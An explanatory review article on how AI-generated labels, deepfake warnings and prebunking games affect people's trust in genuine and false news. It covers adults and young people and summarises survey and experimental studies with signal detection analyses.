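Platforms now label some AI-made posts, which could change how people judge both those posts and the ones around them. In an experiment in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), 1,976 Americans saw 16 headlines, half true and half false. ChatGPT had written half of each kind, and people had written the rest. An "AI-generated" label lowered ratings of accuracy and willingness to share by 2.66 percentage points on average, compared with 9.33 points for a "false" label.

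The AI label lowered belief in true and false headlines by about the same amount. Its effect was also about the same for AI-written headlines and for human-written ones that the researchers had deliberately mislabelled. Without labels, participants rated the AI-written versions slightly more accurate than the human ones, and the label roughly cancelled this advantage.

The second experiment, with 3,003 Americans and Britons, tested why. The label had no reliable effect when participants read that AI had only improved the style or written a first draft from a journalist's sources. When the label came with no explanation, they reacted as if AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. Some of the excess doubt therefore came from a misunderstanding that a clearer label could correct.

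The labels did not reliably change belief in unlabelled headlines or trust in the news in either experiment. In the second, ratings of unlabelled headlines were 0.04 points higher on a six-point scale when other headlines had labels, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.11. This is fairly good evidence against a large spillover from a single session with labels.

Some experiments have found that AI labels lower credibility, while others have found no effect. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) suggests that one reason may be that most of these experiments recruit people who sign up for online studies. The 2025 study used a probability sample of British adults, which represents the population better, and labelled an article as AI-generated for half of them. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy but had little other effect.

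Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) studied image labels in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*. They showed 1,354 adults in the United States and the European Union social media posts that paired real or AI-made images with true or false claims. One group saw no labels, one saw accurate labels on the AI-made images, and one saw some labels on the wrong images. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that saw none.

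| Claim | Picture | How labels changed belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| False | AI-made | Lower |
| True | AI-made | Lower |
| False | Human-made | Higher |
| True | Human-made | No reliable change |

Participants took the label partly as a judgment of whether the claim was true. They doubted true news with an AI-made illustration, and they were more willing to believe a false caption on a real photograph because it had no label. They were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones with labels (average d′ of 0.41) than without (0.47), a statistically significant difference. Their overall tendency to believe or doubt claims (average c) did not change reliably.

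Belief in true claims with real photographs, which make up most honest news, did not fall. However, participants already leaned towards doubt, with an average c of 0.47. Someone with that c and a d′ of 0.47 would accept only about 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones. The posts came from fact-checking sites or were based on posts found there, so they may have looked more dubious than most posts in a normal feed.

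The higher belief in false captions resembles the implied truth effect, in which warnings on some items make the others seem more credible. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. Here the spillover leads to too much belief instead of too much doubt, and it makes unlabelled fakes seem more credible along with genuine items.

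The same paper describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues on Airbnb profiles that were all written by people. Telling participants that a profile was AI-written lowered their trust in it only if they believed they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Most social media feeds also mix human and AI content.

### Dismissing genuine evidence as fake

People embarrassed by a genuine recording benefit when others doubt that it is real. The Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* explains a theory by law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron that as the public learns how realistic deepfakes have become, liars can more persuasively dismiss genuine recordings as AI-made. Chesney and Citron call this advantage the liar's dividend.

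Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians benefit from calling real scandals fake, in five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants read about or watched one of four real scandals in which a politician had said something offensive or embarrassing. In four of the experiments, some then saw the politician respond that the story was fake, and others saw no response. In one version of the response, the politician said that people can no longer know what is true. In the other, the politician accused opponents of spreading lies.

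Both versions raised support for the politician when participants read about the scandal. In the two experiments that also used video, the gains were between 0.15 and 0.24 standard deviations. In the first of these, about 44% of participants who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34% of those who saw a claim of fakery.

When participants had watched the scandal on video, the claims mostly failed. In one of four comparisons, accusing opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. That experiment ran in November 2022, just after the midterm elections, and the other video experiment ran in February 2021. Between the two, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8%. This could explain the different results, but so could heated partisanship after the election or the use of a different recruitment service. Both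 experiments predate today's realistic video generators, so such claims may now work better against video.

The politicians' claims of fakery did not consistently make people doubt the scandal, and they generally did not lower trust in the media. Some supporters may have wanted a reason to stay loyal and not cared much whether the story was true. These claims raised support more than an apology or silence did, and at least as much as a plain denial. Much of the gain may therefore come from denying the story at all, rather than from public anxiety about fakes. To test Chesney and Citron's theory directly, researchers would have to vary how much people know about deepfakes before the politician makes the claim.

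Claiming that a recording is fake does not always persuade people. In a recent case from Sudan, a public figure named Ardol tweeted that a recording was AI-made, arguing that voice samples were publicly available and the technology was advanced enough. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) treats this as a perceived deepfake and compares comments on the tweet with comments on an actual deepfake. Most commenters in the analysis rejected Ardol's claim, pointing to insider jokes and local jargon in the recording that they thought AI could not produce. However, commenters are not a cross-section of the public, and the argument from jargon will weaken as generators improve.

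People may also doubt genuine footage when they gain nothing by doing so. Ternovski and colleagues describe a 2021 case in which Pennsylvania police accused a woman of making a deepfake of high-school cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts later found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video. The arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye".

### Suspicion outside the news

Book buyers face a similar problem, since they can rarely check who wrote a text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) analysed 863 reviews that gave three stars or fewer to 78 Amazon bestsellers. Only 4.4% of the reviews suggested that AI had written the book. The figure was 35% (13 of 37 reviews) for books about generative AI, compared with about 3% across all other categories and less than 6% in each of them.

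This pattern looks more like doubt that varies with the setting than blanket distrust. Some reviewers gave specific evidence, such as an author who did not seem to exist or leftover ChatGPT responses in the text. Others used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow writing. Books about AI may also lead readers to suspect AI authorship, whoever wrote them. Dibia could not establish which books were AI-written, so it is unclear whether the reviewers' suspicions were correct. Dibia also collected only the most visible criticism, and suspicious readers who never bought the book left no review.

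People who use an AI video app can come to doubt other users as well as the videos. In *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*, Shen, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) analysed 254 comments on 41 videos on OpenAI's Sora. Some users suspected that other commenters were bots, and one wrote, "We're in a loop of AIs commenting on AIs." The researchers did not measure how common this suspicion was, and it may be more reasonable on a platform devoted to AI-made videos than among friends.

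### From one session to years of exposure

The table shows the measurable effects on particular items as percentages of each study's rating scale. The comparison is rough because the studies asked different questions.

| Exposure | Items judged | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Warning above the clip (Ternovski and colleagues) | Real speech by an unknown politician | About −12% |
| Warning above the clip (Ternovski and colleagues) | Real clip of Mitt Romney | About −4% |
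| Mistaken AI label (Altay and Gilardi) | Human-written headlines | About −2% |
| AI labels on other headlines (Altay and Gilardi) | Unlabelled headlines | No reliable change |
| More false headlines (Altay and colleagues) | True and false headlines | No reliable change |

In the experiments, people's belief in genuine items fell most when the warning or label was attached to the item itself. When people only saw fakes or labels elsewhere in the session, their belief in individual items fell little or not at all.

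The researchers measured nearly all of these effects within minutes. Ternovski and colleagues did not test how quickly the effect of a warning fades. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in which deepfakes' damage to a politician's image had mostly faded after a week. Seeing a deepfake twice deepened the damage among American participants but did not make its claims more believable. These findings concern the politician in the fake, not belief in genuine videos, but they suggest that a single exposure may have little lasting effect.

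Small effects could still add up if they last until the next exposure. Suppose each warning adds an amount e to a person's doubt, and a proportion r of the existing doubt remains when the next warning arrives. After many warnings, the total approaches

e + er + er² + … = e / (1 − r)

The Romney result gives an e of 0.26 points. If a tenth of the doubt remains each time, r is 0.1 and the total levels off at about 0.29 points, hardly more than after one warning. If nine-tenths remains, the total reaches 2.6 points, enough to move someone from "neither agree nor disagree" almost to "strongly agree" that a genuine video is fake. The experiments estimate e but not r, so they are consistent with both outcomes. The model also assumes that every warning has the same effect, but people might get used to warnings or learn which ones to ignore.

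The comparison groups offer limited evidence about longer exposure, because their members had already lived with whatever fakes and warnings were in circulation. If years of exposure had produced strong blanket distrust of video, it should have shown in the tests described in the previous section. Xue and colleagues' participants did not lean towards doubt in late 2025. However, half the clips they saw were AI-made, so they may still be too suspicious in ordinary feeds.

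There is even less evidence about the effects of growing up with synthetic media. These experiments recruited adults, and none of the results above separates younger participants from older ones. More than half of the participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study were under 35 and only 3% were 65 or over, so its findings on labels mostly describe younger adults. A ten-year-old lacks an adult's decades of experience with recordings that were usually genuine, so a warning about deepfakes might change their expectations more than an adult's, or it might only repeat what they already assumed.

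## Do today's young people distrust everything?

Most of the spillover experiments recruited adults, but researchers have surveyed people as young as eight about trust. The answers can show whether young people doubt every source or only some, and whether they still think checking is worthwhile, but not whether their trust is well placed.

Some young people describe a general loss of trust. In *What this teenager wants you to know about the damaging effects*, the American teenager Mary Ruskell writes that doubt "is rampant among my friends". Her classmates respond to the news, history and even their textbooks with remarks such as "Might be true" and "I don't believe that".

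Such remarks could come from people who distrust everything, from people who distrust institutions but trust individual influencers, or from teenagers expressing ordinary caution in their own way. The table lists the answers each attitude should produce.

| Attitude | Trust in news organisations | Trust in creators and friends | Response to a doubtful story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrust of everything | Low | Low | Ignores it, or sees no point in checking |
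| Trust moved to individuals | Low | High | Asks a creator or reads the comments |
| Ordinary caution | Depends on the outlet | Depends on the person | Compares it with a source they trust |

A single figure for "trust in the news" can't separate these attitudes. Researchers need answers about several sources, preferably from the same people.

### Trust in news organisations and social media

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, regularly asks US adults how much they trust information from national news organisations, local news organisations and social media sites. Its *Americans’ Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026) gives the results for 5,193 adults in September 2026. The table compares them with Pew's figures from September 2025 and with its 2022 figures, which the World Economic Forum (2022) republished. It counts everyone who had "a lot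 of" or "some" trust.

| Source of information | Aged 18–29, 2022 | Aged 18–29, 2025 | Aged 18–29, 2026 | Aged 65 and over, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National news organisations | 56% | 51% | 60% | 70% |
| Local news organisations | 62% | 65% | 72% | 81% |
| Social media sites | 50% | 50% | 52% | 25% |

In 2026, 72% of adults under 30 had at least some trust in local news, so no more than 28% can have distrusted all three sources. The shares trusting local news and social media add up to 124%, so at least 24% must have trusted both. Few young Americans can therefore be said to trust nothing, although "some trust" is a low bar.

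Age also matters less than it appears to in the table. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 54% of those under 30 trusted national news in 2026, the same share as those 65 and over. Among Democrats, the figures were 65% and 86%. Most of the age gap therefore comes from the very high trust of older Democrats.

Trust figures are lower when the question is stricter. The Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, asks people in many countries whether they agree that "you can trust most news most of the time". *Understanding Young News Audiences at a Time of Rapid Change* (Robertson, Ross Arguedas and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37% of people aged 18 to 24 in 18 countries agreed in 2025, compared with 46% of those aged 55 and over. But someone who doesn't trust "most news" may still trust a particular newspaper. In 2024, 64% of people aged 18 to 24 thought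 the news media did a good job of keeping them up to date, and 10% thought they did a bad job.

### Have creators replaced journalists?

Much of the evidence that young people have transferred their trust to individuals measures attention, and people can pay attention to someone for being funny or easy to follow without thinking them reliable. Robertson and colleagues report that in 2025, 51% of people aged 18 to 24 who got news on social media paid most attention there to creators or personalities, and 39% to traditional media or journalists. Among those aged 55 and over, the preference was reversed. In Europe and Latin America, even the youngest adults paid more attention to traditional media. Robertson and colleagues also found that the people most likely to get news from creators were the most likely to get it from mainstream outlets, which suggests that many are simply keen on news.

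Pew's figures don't suggest that young Americans have moved their trust from news to social media either. Between 2022 and 2025, trust in national news among those under 30 fell from 56% to 51%, but their trust in social media stayed at 50%. They do have a broader idea than older adults of who counts as a journalist. *Young Adults and the Future of News* (Forman-Katz, Lipka and colleagues, 2025) reports that in April 2025, 41% of adults under 30 said that someone who makes their own news videos or posts on social media is a journalist, compared with 14% of those 65 and over. But 80% of the younger group also counted newspaper and news-website writers as journalists, slightly more than the older group's 73%.

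Teenagers gave similar answers in a US survey of 1,009 people aged 13 to 17 and 1,092 adults, which the American Press Institute ran with the Associated Press-NORC Center and two universities. Among the teenagers, 81% got news and information from influencers at least sometimes. When asked how well different sources verify facts and help people understand the world, older adults had markedly more confidence in local and national outlets than in creators, while teenagers and young adults spread their confidence more evenly.

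A cautious person should trust reliable sources more than unreliable ones. A teenager who gives a local newspaper and an unknown creator the same moderate trust doesn't distrust everything, but may be no better at choosing between them than someone who does. Whether this equal trust is poor judgement depends on which creators the teenager follows, since some do careful reporting. The survey question covered creators as a group, so its results can't settle this.

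Some young adults gave Pew weak reasons for trusting people online. A 28-year-old man trusted X most because "if everyone can post on it, it's not biased to me". Open access may stop one owner from choosing every story, but it doesn't make a particular post true. A 21-year-old man said he would probably trust an influencer he already agreed with more than a news site, which is the partisan bias that Gawronski and colleagues measure.

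When a story matters, young people still turn to the news media about as often as older people do. Robertson and colleagues report how people in 48 countries and territories said in 2025 that they would check something important they suspected was false. They could choose several answers.

| Where they would go to check | Aged 18–34 | Aged 35 and over |
|---|---|---|
| A news source they trust | 36% | 39% |
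| Comments from other users | 22% | 17% |
| A social media or video network | 21% | 12% |
| An AI chatbot | 13% | 7% |

Younger people still check news organisations, but they have added other sources, such as comments and chatbots. These may repeat the original mistake, so checking more sources doesn't guarantee a more accurate answer.

### Teenagers and AI-made pictures

Surveys about AI-made material address the effects of growing up with fakes more directly, though they mostly cover experiences and worries. Between March and May 2024, Ipsos surveyed 1,045 US parents and one of each parent's children aged 13 to 18 for Common Sense Media, an American organisation that studies children's use of media. Ruskell reports that 46% of the teenagers knew or suspected that online content had misled them, and 54% had seen visual content that was "real, but misleading".

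More than 70% of the teenagers who had come across deceptive visual content said it had changed how they viewed the accuracy of what they see. Ruskell presents the survey as evidence that teenagers increasingly distrust online content, but a single survey can't show a trend. Both calibrated skepticism and blanket distrust would also produce this answer, since anyone who believed every picture before being fooled should change their mind.

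Ruskell's essay has a gloomy tone, but Ruskell still looks for evidence instead of assuming that everything is false. Ruskell distrusts most pictures unless someone familiar posted them, looks for extra fingers, and reads the comments to see whether other people believe a post. These checks can fail, because newer generators rarely draw extra fingers and friends pass on things that strangers made. The essay itself opens with a friend showing a video of a capybara treading water like a person.

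The remarks about textbooks are harder to explain as caution, since AI-made pictures on Instagram are no reason to doubt a history book. Ruskell adds that teachers had warned against believing everything online since third grade, and that AI had mainly changed how trustworthy photographs seemed. Some of the doubt in that classroom may therefore predate image generators.

British children report a similar mixture of worry and confidence. For Safer Internet Day 2026, Nominet's *Awareness, Transparency, and Trust* asked people aged 8 to 17 about AI-made content. Nominet runs the .uk internet domain.

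| Statement | Share of 8- to 17-year-olds |
|---|---|
| They can easily tell when pictures, videos or writing were made by AI | 41% |
| They have seen something they thought was real and later found out was AI-made | 44% |
| They worry about not being able to tell whether something is real or AI-made | 60% |
| It is getting harder to tell | 75% |
| They would like more labels on AI-made pictures or videos | 42% |
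| They believe everything that AI tells them | 31% |

At least 16% must have said both that they can easily tell and that it is getting harder, because the two shares add up to 116%. In the last row of the table, nearly a third said they believe everything AI tells them, which is the opposite of blanket distrust, while 43% disagreed. Many young people may therefore doubt AI-made pictures yet accept what a chatbot says.

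Teenagers' wish for labels also counts against the idea that they distrust everything. In the Common Sense survey, 73% of teenagers wanted a label or watermark on AI-made content, so they seem to want help telling it apart from other content. Someone who thought all sources were dishonest would have little use for a label, because a dishonest source could leave it off.

### Are they less trusting than earlier young people?

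Robertson and colleagues compared people aged 18 to 24 in the same 18 countries in 2015 and 2025. In 2015, 41% agreed that they could trust most news most of the time, four points more than in 2025. Comparing people of the same age removes differences due to age, but not those due to the year. With about 3,500 people in each sample, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, although people who join online panels are not a random selection of the population.

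Trust fell at every other age too.

| Age group | Change in trust, 2015 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| 18–24 | −4 points |
| 25–34 | −2 points |
| 35–44 | −10 points |
| 45–54 | −11 points |
| 55 and over | −5 points |

Trust fell less among the newest adults than among people in their late thirties to early fifties, who had spent their childhoods with television and newspapers. If childhood exposure to fakes had made the newest adults unusually distrustful, their trust should have fallen further than everyone else's. The gap between the youngest and oldest groups barely changed, from ten points to nine. Most of the decline therefore looks like an effect of the period, which affected all ages.

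Young people do not seem to grow more trusting with age, at least in this decade. Those who were 18 to 24 in 2015 were 28 to 34 in 2025, when about 40% of 25-to-34-year-olds trusted most news, nearly the same as the 41% of a decade before. This is only a rough comparison because Robertson and colleagues grouped people by age and did not follow birth cohorts.

In the United States, trust rises and falls too quickly for upbringing to explain. Pew Research Center recorded its lowest trust in national news among adults under 30 in 2022, tied with 2021. By September 2026 it was four points higher, and trust in local news was ten points higher, even though realistic image and video generators had spread widely in between. Pew's *How Americans’ trust in information from news organizations and social media sites* (2025) reports that trust in national news among adults of all ages dropped by 11 points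 in the six months to September 2025. A year later, it had recovered more than half of that loss. Elections and changes of government may affect survey answers more than fakes do.

The American recovery was not worldwide. The University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low* reports that trust had fallen in 29 of 48 markets in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of almost 100,000 people. Across all ages, 37% trusted most news.

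None of these comparisons includes anyone who grew up with realistic fakes. The youngest people in the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey were about 15 when image generators opened to the public, and the youngest in Pew's 2026 survey were about 14.

Young people's use of news has changed more than their trust in it. Across nine countries, the share of people aged 18 to 24 who follow news daily fell from 79% in 2017 to 64% in 2025, while among those 55 and over it fell from 92% to 87%. Between 2013 and 2025, the share who were "very" or "extremely" interested in news fell from 60% to 35% in the younger group and from 80% to 52% in the older group. In the United States, 70% of adults under 30 told Pew in early 2025 that they mostly get political news because they happen to come across it. People who come across news by accident may know less about which outlets are reliable, even if they distrust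 outlets no more than young people used to.

### A "crisis of trust" among Polish students

One study seems to show blanket distrust. In *Gen Z and the crisis of trust*, Urbaniak, Grodzki and Phillips (2025) played eight short news items, read by an AI-generated presenter, to 47 students at a university in Poznań, Poland. The students knew that some stories were true and some false, but not how many of each. They rated each story on a five-point scale from "definitely true" to "definitely false", with "hard to say" in the middle.

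Polskie Radio's *Polish study finds Gen Z faces crisis of trust* (2026) states that the researchers invented the content, but four of the eight stories were true. The table combines the two levels of belief into one figure and the two levels of disbelief into another. Some rows add up to 101% because of rounding.

| Story | True or false | Believed | Hard to say | Disbelieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
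| Life expectancy in Africa is falling | False | 26% | 15% | 60% |
| Italy will rebuild the Colosseum with a modern roof | False | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| An airline will count passengers' shoes and belts as baggage | False | 26% | 26% | 49% |
| Depression is declining among young people | False | 6% | 11% | 83% |
| Sewage has closed beaches in England and Wales | True | 17% | 23% | 60% |
| British schools will pilot Latin lessons | True | 40% | 28% | 32% |
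| A Tokyo school proposes Armani uniforms | True | 23% | 9% | 68% |
| Spain's prime minister suggests giving up ties to save energy | True | 30% | 15% | 55% |

On average, students believed 28% of the true stories and 17% of the false ones. If "hard to say" counts as not believing, d′ is about 0.4 and c is about 0.8. The students could barely tell true stories from false ones, and they leaned towards rejection as strongly as Reader B in the first section. Leaving out the undecided answers lowers c only to about 0.6. This is the strongest lean towards doubt among the results on young people in the preceding sections.

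The choice of stories probably explains much of it. Urbaniak and colleagues describe the sewage report as "seemingly absurd" though factual, and the stories about designer uniforms and a prime minister's advice on ties are similarly odd. The students rejected true stories that sounded like jokes and did best on the plainest one, about Latin. In daily life, a bizarre story is more likely to be false than a dull one, so doubting bizarre stories could be well calibrated. To show a crisis of trust, the researchers would also have needed some ordinary true stories and older participants, who might have found Armani uniforms just as unlikely. An AI presenter may have added to the suspicion.

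Urbaniak told the Polish press agency that participants rarely declared certainty and preferred answers such as "it may not be true". The Polish data fits only part of this description, because students were rarely certain that a story was true but often certain that one was false. Averaged over the eight stories, about 1% of answers were "definitely true" and 36% were "definitely false", and 40% of students were sure that the true story about Armani was false. This asymmetry is the paper's best evidence of distrust, but it may also reflect how the task worked. One absurd detail is enough to convince someone that a story is invented, while nothing in a short clip could prove that it is true.

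The students' knowledge affected their answers. Most were certain that the story about declining depression was false, and their university had recently publicised a new mental-health programme. The researchers ran the same test with 47 Americans. In the Colosseum story, the government would add glass, steel and plastic to the building at a cost of 173 million euros. Polskie Radio reports that 37% of the Americans thought this probably true and 9% definitely true. The difference of about 35 points between the two groups is too large to be chance, even with so few people. But the Americans' answers do not look like distrust, since nearly half of them believed a story that most Poles found ridiculous, perhaps because Poles know more about how Europeans treat ancient monuments.

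Urbaniak and colleagues call their study a pilot and warn against generalising from it. The Polish sample was mostly young women at a selective university. The results support the narrower conclusion that young people who know little about a subject judge a story by how strange it sounds, and so may doubt too much or too little.

### What 15-year-olds say they check

Far more young people answered questions about their habits in PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds. More than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took part in 2025. Students reported whether they check how credible a source is and whether they trust scientific evidence more than common sense. The table gives the average for OECD countries, which are mostly wealthy.

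| | Trusts scientific evidence more | Relies on common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Checks sources | 46% | 37% |
| Doesn't check sources | 11% | 5% |

A student who thinks that no source is worth checking and that science is no better than a hunch would be in the bottom right-hand cell. Only 5% of students are there, and some of them may be trusting students who never thought to check. This kind of cynicism therefore seems rare, if the students described themselves accurately.

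The OECD instead concludes that over half of students may be vulnerable to misinformation, because only 46% said they both check sources and put science first. That conclusion depends on treating common sense as a weakness, but common sense helped the Poles reject the Colosseum story, even though it misled them about the ties. Students who said they check sources were also less likely to put science first (about 55%) than those who said they don't (roughly two-thirds). Students who trust science may see less need to check, or many students may say they check because they know it is the right answer.

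Since the answers are self-reported, the 83% who say they check sources may include many who seldom do. PISA's reading test offers some reason for doubt. Average reading scores in OECD countries fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, and the recent losses include skills such as evaluating information and connecting several sources. "Hasty reading", in which students read quickly but inaccurately, nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9%. Some of these students may have put little effort into a test that doesn't affect their grades. Still, a student who skims and misreads a page will not check it well, even if they say they check sources.

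Nominet's figures raise the same doubt about checking. Of the British children, 54% said they often check whether what AI tells them is correct, but only 17% said they had ever seen AI give untrue information or make things up. Either the chatbots made few mistakes on the questions these children asked, or many of the checks were too brief to catch the mistakes.

### Does cynicism lead to avoidance or conspiracy theories?

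Avoiding the news is a doubtful sign of cynicism. Robertson and colleagues report that 42% of people aged 18 to 24 sometimes or often avoided the news in 2025, up from 30% in 2017. But the 2025 figure was 40 to 43% in every age group under 55, and 37% among those 55 and over. Avoiders could give several reasons, and these differed more by age.

| Reason for avoiding news | Avoiders aged 18–24 | Avoiders aged 55 and over |
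|---|---|---|
| It has a bad effect on their mood | 34% | 40% |
| It is untrustworthy or biased | 25% | 33% |
| It doesn't seem relevant to their life | 21% | 16% |
| It is hard to follow or understand | 15% | 5% |

Young people who avoid the news were less likely than older avoiders to blame untrustworthy news, and three times as likely to find the news hard to understand. A woman of 24 told Pew that she tries to avoid it "for my sanity". Among Americans under 30, 33% said the news often makes them feel scared, and 33% said it often makes them feel confused. More doubt or more trust would not give someone confused by a running story the background they need. However, these tables don't show whether the most distrustful young people avoid news more than others their age, because that would require comparing each person's trust with their own avoidance.

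Better evidence links cynicism with believing falsehoods. Puebla and colleagues found this association among Chilean students, and YouGov's survey provided tentative evidence of it among younger American adults. A person who thinks official sources lie may easily believe a story about their lies, but it is unclear whether the distrust or the false belief comes first.

People who often see inaccurate news are also more likely to be unsure what is true. Among US adults of all ages, Pew Research Center found that 59% of those who often come across inaccurate news say it is hard to know what is true, compared with 31% of those who rarely or never do. The link could run either way, because people who find it hard to judge news may also be more likely to suspect that accurate news is false.

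According to Polskie Radio, a 2025 review of more than 150 studies of people aged 5 to 25 found that many overestimate their ability to spot false information and often respond to it by ignoring it. A careful person with limited time might ignore a dubious post because it doesn't matter, while a cynic might ignore it because they think nothing can be known. Surveys that record only what young people do with such a post will count the two together.

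## Does prebunking teach discernment or general doubt?

Prebunking means warning people about manipulation techniques and showing them weakened examples before they encounter the real thing. If it teaches people which items deserve doubt, it promotes calibrated skepticism. But it could also work like the deepfake warnings that Ternovski and colleagues tested, which made people more suspicious of real and fake videos alike. Psychologists have tested prebunking on tens of thousands of people, and since 2023 they have argued over which effect it has.

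### A game and a video

Prebunking draws on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s. He proposed that hearing a weak argument against a belief would help people resist stronger attacks on it, much as exposure to a weakened virus in a vaccine helps the body resist the real one. According to van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a psychological inoculation warns people that someone may try to mislead them and refutes the falsehood before they meet it. Some inoculations deal with a single false claim, while others teach people to recognize a technique that many false claims share, such as emotional manipulation.

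The best-known example is Bad News, an online game in which the player plays a creator of fake news, choosing which false stories to post and watching two meters, one for followers and one for credibility. The game introduces six techniques in turn: impersonating people, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. The player earns a badge for each technique and wins by completing all six, but loses if credibility falls to zero. The final number of followers is the score.

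The game takes about 15 minutes. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reports that people had played it more than a million times. A related game, Go Viral!, takes about five minutes and covers three techniques used in false claims about COVID-19.

Videos take less effort, since viewers only have to watch. A hypothetical video about emotional language might open with a warning that some posts use fear to stop people thinking. It could then show the headline "Parents horrified by what schools hide in the milk", followed by an explanation that "horrified" and "hide" create alarm without giving any facts, and a plainer version, "School milk supplier changes its packaging". The viewer then returns to the feed, where real headlines may use the same trick.

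Van der Linden and colleagues describe a field study on YouTube in which such videos made viewers better at recognising manipulation techniques. Google has since shown prebunking videos to millions of people. *A Practical Guide to Prebunking Misinformation*, by the University of Cambridge, BBC Media Action and Google's Jigsaw, is meant to help people with no background in psychology make their own.

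### How extra doubt can look like better judgement

Early studies mostly measured whether people believed false items less after an inoculation. Some researchers collected ratings of true items but left them out of the main analysis or did not report them. Large reviews can have the same limit. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* pooled 40 studies with 85,373 participants, but its two outcomes were how credible people found misleading content and how likely they were to share it, so someone who had stopped believing anything would score well on both.

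Other studies compared average ratings of true and false items, and counted a wider gap as better judgement. This is fairer, but the gap can also widen when people become more doubtful without judging any better. Suppose a reader's ability to tell true from false stays at a d′ of 2. At first they lean heavily towards belief, and then two rounds of warnings make them more doubtful. The table applies the formulas from the first section to this example.

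| | c | True items believed | False items believed | Gap | Errors per 100 items if 5 are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | −1 | 98% | 50% | 48 points | about 5 |
| After the first warning | 0 | 84% | 16% | 68 points | about 16 |
| After the second warning | 1 | 50% | 2% | 48 points | about 48 |

The first warning lowers belief in false items by 34 points and belief in true ones by 14, so a researcher who looked at the gap between the two would report a clear success. The reader would make fewer errors than before in a test where half the items are false, but three times as many in a feed where 5 items in 100 are false. The second warning adds the same amount of doubt as the first but cancels the apparent gain.

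### What a ROC curve measures

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves to separate discernment from general doubt. They reanalysed studies in which participants rated news items from 1 to 7 before and after playing a game. To draw a ROC curve, a researcher treats every rating of 7 as "true" and everything lower as "false", and calculates the share of true items accepted (H) and the share of false items accepted (F). The researcher repeats this with ratings of 6 and above, 5 and above, and so on, and plots each pair with F along the bottom and H up the side.

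For someone who is guessing, H equals F at every cut-off, so the points form a diagonal line. The better someone tells true from false, the further the curve bows above that diagonal. General doubt instead moves the points down and to the left along the same curve, because the person accepts fewer items of both kinds.

The area under the curve therefore measures the ability to tell true items from false ones separately from doubt. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting, and it equals the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Suppose a player rates two true items 6 and 4, and two false items 4 and 2. Of the four possible pairs of a true and a false item, the true item is rated higher in three and the ratings tie in one, so the area is 3.5 ÷ 4 = 0.875. If the game makes the player lower every rating by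 one point, the average rating of the false items falls from 3 to 2, but the area is still 0.875.

### Five studies of the games, reanalysed

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham applied this method to five published papers, four on Bad News and one on Go Viral!. They measured bias on a scale from −1 (always leaning towards belief) to 1 (always leaning towards doubt). The table shows some of their results.

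| Group | Area under the curve, before and after | Bias, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 13,564 players of Bad News (2019) | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| 96 players of Bad News (2020) | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| 102 people in the control group for that study | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| 151 players of Go Viral! (2021) | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |
| 235 people in the control group for that study | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.08, 0.11 |

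One study concluded that prebunking games did not improve people's ability to tell true from false when the true and false items were comparable, but made players more likely to rate everything as false. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports a separate experiment in which playing made people more doubtful and had little or no effect on this ability. It also notes that players may have changed how they used the rating scale without changing what they believed.

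The largest study is harder to interpret. The area rose from 0.88 to 0.91, a change too consistent across 13,564 players to be chance, but Modirrousta-Galian and Higham call the effect almost negligible. Players accepted true items about as often as before and false items less often. That pattern raises both ability and measured doubt, so the shift towards doubt does not mean that players started rejecting true news. However, the study had no control group, everyone rated the same five items twice, and the researchers wrote the three false items to illustrate techniques that the game teaches.

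The individual results don't rule out a small gain in ability. The area rose by an average of 0.02 in the eight groups that played a game and hardly changed in the five control groups. If the bell-curve model holds, a rise of 0.02 corresponds to about 0.1 in d′. The average is rough because it weights a group of 54 players the same as one of 13,564, but most of the groups were too small to detect a gain of that size individually. The evidence for added doubt is stronger than the evidence for a gain in ability, since bias rose by about 0.15 in the groups that played and 0.04 in the control groups.

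### Two larger analyses that disagree

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos improved people's ability to tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more doubtful overall. Van der Linden, a co-author, helped create Bad News.

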